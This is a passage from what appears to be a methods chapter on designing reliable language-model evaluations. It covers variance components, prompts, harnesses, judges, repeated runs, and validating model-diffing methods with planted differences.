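To reach a coefficient of 0.8 with a crossed design, the evaluator would need about 850 items and 19 prompts, or 16,000 calls per model. Giving each item only one of the prompts takes far fewer calls. With 2,000 items divided among 25 prompts, the error variance is 0.04/2,000 + 0.0009/25 + 0.08/2,000, and the coefficient is 0.81 for 2,000 calls per model. The comparison is still paired as long as every model gets the same prompt for the same item. But this design needs more than twice as many items, so it makes sense only where items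 are easy to produce.

The pilot still has to be crossed, because a pilot with one prompt would lead the evaluator to overestimate the variance between models. With these components and 200 items, the models' averages would have a variance of 0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.12/200, or 0.0019. The evaluator can estimate the last term and subtract it, which leaves 0.0013. The evaluator would take this for the variance between models, although more than two thirds of it comes from the prompt.

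### Why profiles need a different calculation

A profile consists of the model-by-item interaction, so that term moves from the error to the numerator. The reliability of a model's departure from its own average on a single item is approximately

profile coefficient = model-by-item/(model-by-item + residual/prompts)

The model-by-prompt term drops out because a prompt that suits a model raises its score on all items equally, so subtracting the model's average removes the effect. The departure on any one item becomes more reliable only with more prompts or attempts at that item, not with more items.

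Most people want a profile of topics, not of single items. The evaluator then has to divide the interaction into a part that all items in a topic share and a part specific to each item. Suppose 0.002 of the 0.04 belongs to topics and 0.038 to items within topics, and the test has ten topics of equal size. For a topic, the item-specific part is error again, and

topic coefficient = 0.002/(0.002 + 0.038/items per topic + 0.08/calls per topic)

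| Design | Ranking | Single items | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 prompt | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 200 items, 5 prompts | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 100 items, 10 prompts | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

Different purposes call for different test designs, even with the same models, components and budget. A test optimised for ranking may therefore be less dependable for breaking down results by topic.

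The choice of items also changes, because picking them by Fisher information on a single ability tends to drop the rarer topics. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, another chapter of its textbook, describes an alternative, D-optimal design, which chooses the set of items that leaves the least joint uncertainty about several abilities. A set that measured mathematics precisely and grammar hardly at all would do badly by this criterion.

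### How much repeated runs help

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of repeated runs on programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems, under two prompts, and an automatic judge marked every program. They then calculated the largest factor by which repetition could reduce the variance of a model's score:

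ceiling = 1 + variance between runs/variance between problems

The median was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, which left little random variation to average out.

This seems to contradict Wang, who found that averaging over attempts could make a comparison several times as sensitive. The difference is partly because Zhou and colleagues' ceiling applies to one model's score. Pairing removes the problems' general difficulty, so luck makes up more of the remaining error. In the invented example, the ceiling for a paired comparison under one prompt would be at most 3 (1 + 0.08/0.04). It would be above 5 by Wang's estimate for models of similar accuracy.

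Zhou and colleagues also compared the models in pairs, but five runs per problem still could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard, probably because 99 problems were too few. They used a temperature of 0.3 and warn that repeating runs may help more at the higher temperatures common in code evaluation. They have released the pass/fail results, so anyone could calculate the ceiling for paired comparisons directly.

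The best number of runs also depends on what a new item costs:

best number of runs = √((variance between runs/variance between items) × (cost of an item/cost of a run))

If writing and checking an item costs as much as ten runs, Zhou and colleagues' typical ratio of 0.28 justifies about 1.7 runs per item, and a paired comparison with a ratio of 2 would justify four or five. Their strongest argument for repetition is that without any, an evaluator cannot know whether more would help. Two or three runs per item in a pilot are enough to estimate these variances roughly.

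### Prompts, harnesses and judges

Messing's results on MMLU also support adding new questions rather than repeating old ones. Spending two thirds of the calls on reruns gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that of a design based on a pilot, which used all the available questions before adding prompts. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the error variance.

That figure is for estimating accuracy. An evaluator comparing models on the same questions should instead base the plan on the interaction between questions and models, which accounted for 10.5%.

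For agents, the harness can matter more than the wording. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals accounted only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. Intervals that also accounted for variation across tasks and harnesses separated none. The model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This alone gives the difference between two models measured under one harness a standard error of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points.

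When another language model judges the answers, it adds a further source of error. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the error variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. However, a judge changes the ranking only if it shifts some models' scores more than others', and Messing's analysis does not separate this interaction between judges and models.

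Anand measured it on several sets of open-ended questions. With one judge and unlimited items, the coefficient approaches

ceiling = system/(system + system-by-judge)

On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, this came to 0.798 for a panel of six current judges, so a single judge could never reach 0.8, but five judges could with 30 items. With 120 calls per system, the best design used 30 items, four judges and one run.

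Asking which of two answers is better nearly removed the problem, raising the ceiling to 0.986, although this estimate is based on only 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so every comparison has to run in both orders.

### Validation on new items

Variance components from a pilot are only estimates, and if the evaluator also used the pilot to choose items, some will have been chosen because they happened to do well in it. The evaluator should therefore keep the design fixed, write new items by the same rules, and run the test again. If the coefficient on the new items is well below the prediction, the pilot was unrepresentative or the selection was too aggressive. Disagreements found by a search should be retested in the same way, because selecting them exaggerates the difference between models.

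Selecting items that separate systems can also raise the system-by-item variance, so a test built this way needs checking for both that and the variance between systems. Anand kept the items on which a few pilot systems' scores varied most. The resulting test had ten times MT-Bench's variance between systems (0.456 against 0.044), but the system-by-item variance also rose, from 0.286 to 0.474, because items that separate systems may rank them in different orders. The selected test beat MT-Bench but not Arena-Hard, the best of the three public sets in the study.

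### Validation with planted differences

Testing on new items shows whether a result repeats, but not whether it is true. Kempf and colleagues point out that researchers comparing model-diffing methods rarely know the correct answer. This is a reason to plant known differences in the models, as AuditBench does.

In a fair trial, the evaluator would give every method the same number of calls and the same pairs of models, without revealing which pairs differ. Some pairs should differ in average score, some should have the same average but opposite strengths, and some should differ in a behaviour that appears on one request in 1,000. Many pairs should be two copies of one model. The evaluator then counts how many real differences each method detects and how often it reports a difference between identical models.

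A method that detects more differences can still produce less trustworthy reports. In a hypothetical example, method A detects 90% of planted differences and raises a false alarm on 30% of identical pairs, while method B detects 70% and raises a false alarm on 4%. If 100 of 1,000 pairs really differ, A will report 360 differences, of which 90 are real, and B will report 106, of which 70 are real. The trial also needs enough identical pairs to measure the false-alarm rate. To conclude with 95% confidence that this rate is below 5%, the evaluator needs at least 59 identical pairs, with no false alarms on any of them.

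*Measured or Real?* compared two procedures for naming a stable winner between two models. The first named a winner in 254 of 270 real pairs and the second in 221. When comparing models with themselves, the first named a false winner 18.7% of the time and the second 3.6%, so the first procedure's higher count does not by itself show that it is more sensitive.

Before the work on border inputs, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues ran a large trial of this kind, reported in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by training them further, removing parameters or adding noise, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. They compared each original with itself 1,000 times and with each altered version 1,000 times. The score below is the chance that a method measures a larger difference when comparing the original with an altered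 version than when comparing the original with itself.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of 50-token responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The budgets were very unequal, but the cheapest method still scored highest, so equal budgets would only have strengthened the result. The method's lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the intervals overlap. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on one large gateway provided.

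Claims about profiles need a null case that has general effects but no interactions. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built 150 such datasets in *LLM GerryMandering* to test audits of how models treat people with several identities. Suppose a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. A Muslim woman is then √(3² + 4²), or five, points from the reference. A common rule counts this as an interaction because five exceeds both three and four, even though the two effects only add.

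That rule, with its usual significance test, produced an average of 66.1 false alarms among the 738 combinations in each dataset. Rahul and colleagues' method, which compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects, produced an average of 0.09. When they planted real interactions, their method found 84% of them, while the common rule found 32% even with an improved significance test. For a model's profile, the equivalent of that sum is a prediction that combines the model's general level with the item's difficulty.

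The way researchers plant a difference can also decide the result. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to show harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often. Four techniques that read or alter a model's activations still revealed the same quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Quirks mixed into the model's ordinary training were often harder to find than those added afterwards, and quirks learned from another model's output were generally much harder still.

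These results are for techniques that need access to a model's internals, and tests that use only its answers may be less affected. A trial should still plant each difference in several ways and report the results for each way separately, because an average over easy and hard cases depends on how many of each the researchers included.

### Cost, model families and ageing items

The full procedure is expensive, but a much smaller version provides most of the benefit. On AILuminate, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. Using all five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as that baseline and cut the error by only another 5%. An evaluator with little money should spend it on a pilot and then on reducing whichever source of error turns out to be largest.

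The number of independent models is harder to increase. If the invented variance of 0.0004 came from ten models, its 95% interval would run from about 0.0002 to 0.0013, even if the pilot had measured each model perfectly. The coefficient of 0.47 could then be from 0.29 to 0.74. If the ten models came from only three families, the coefficient would be even less certain, because models from one developer tend to resemble each other.

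Prompt variants don't solve this. Anand tested 14 models with three prompt configurations each, making 42 systems, and on MT-Bench more than half the variance between systems came from the configurations. Counting only differences between models lowered the ceiling for a nine-judge panel from 0.600 to 0.404. Anand therefore recommends reporting the smallest detectable gap, which depends on the error variances and not on the variance between models. In his data, the interval for this gap was about 7% either way, while the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself. But his formula gives a gap just large enough to be significant, so a test would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. Multiplying the formula's result by 1.43 gives the gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting.

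Items also lose their value as models improve. For a test scored by ability, Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for reliability at a particular level:

reliability = 1 − 1/(test information × variance of ability)

With 100 equally discriminating items and a variance of 1, reliability is 0.96 for models with a 50% chance of passing each item, but only 0.49 for models with a 98% chance. A single reliability coefficient for all models would hide this drop. Anand's selected items had the same weakness, since differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores over the whole panel but 1.9% among the ten strongest current models.

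An evaluator should add harder items and repeat the pilot on recent models. They should also keep some items private, because *Efficiency* warns that heavy use of one pool increases the risk that its items end up in training data. When replacing old items with new ones, the evaluator should test several models on both sets, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the models. They can then move the old items to the set for detecting change.
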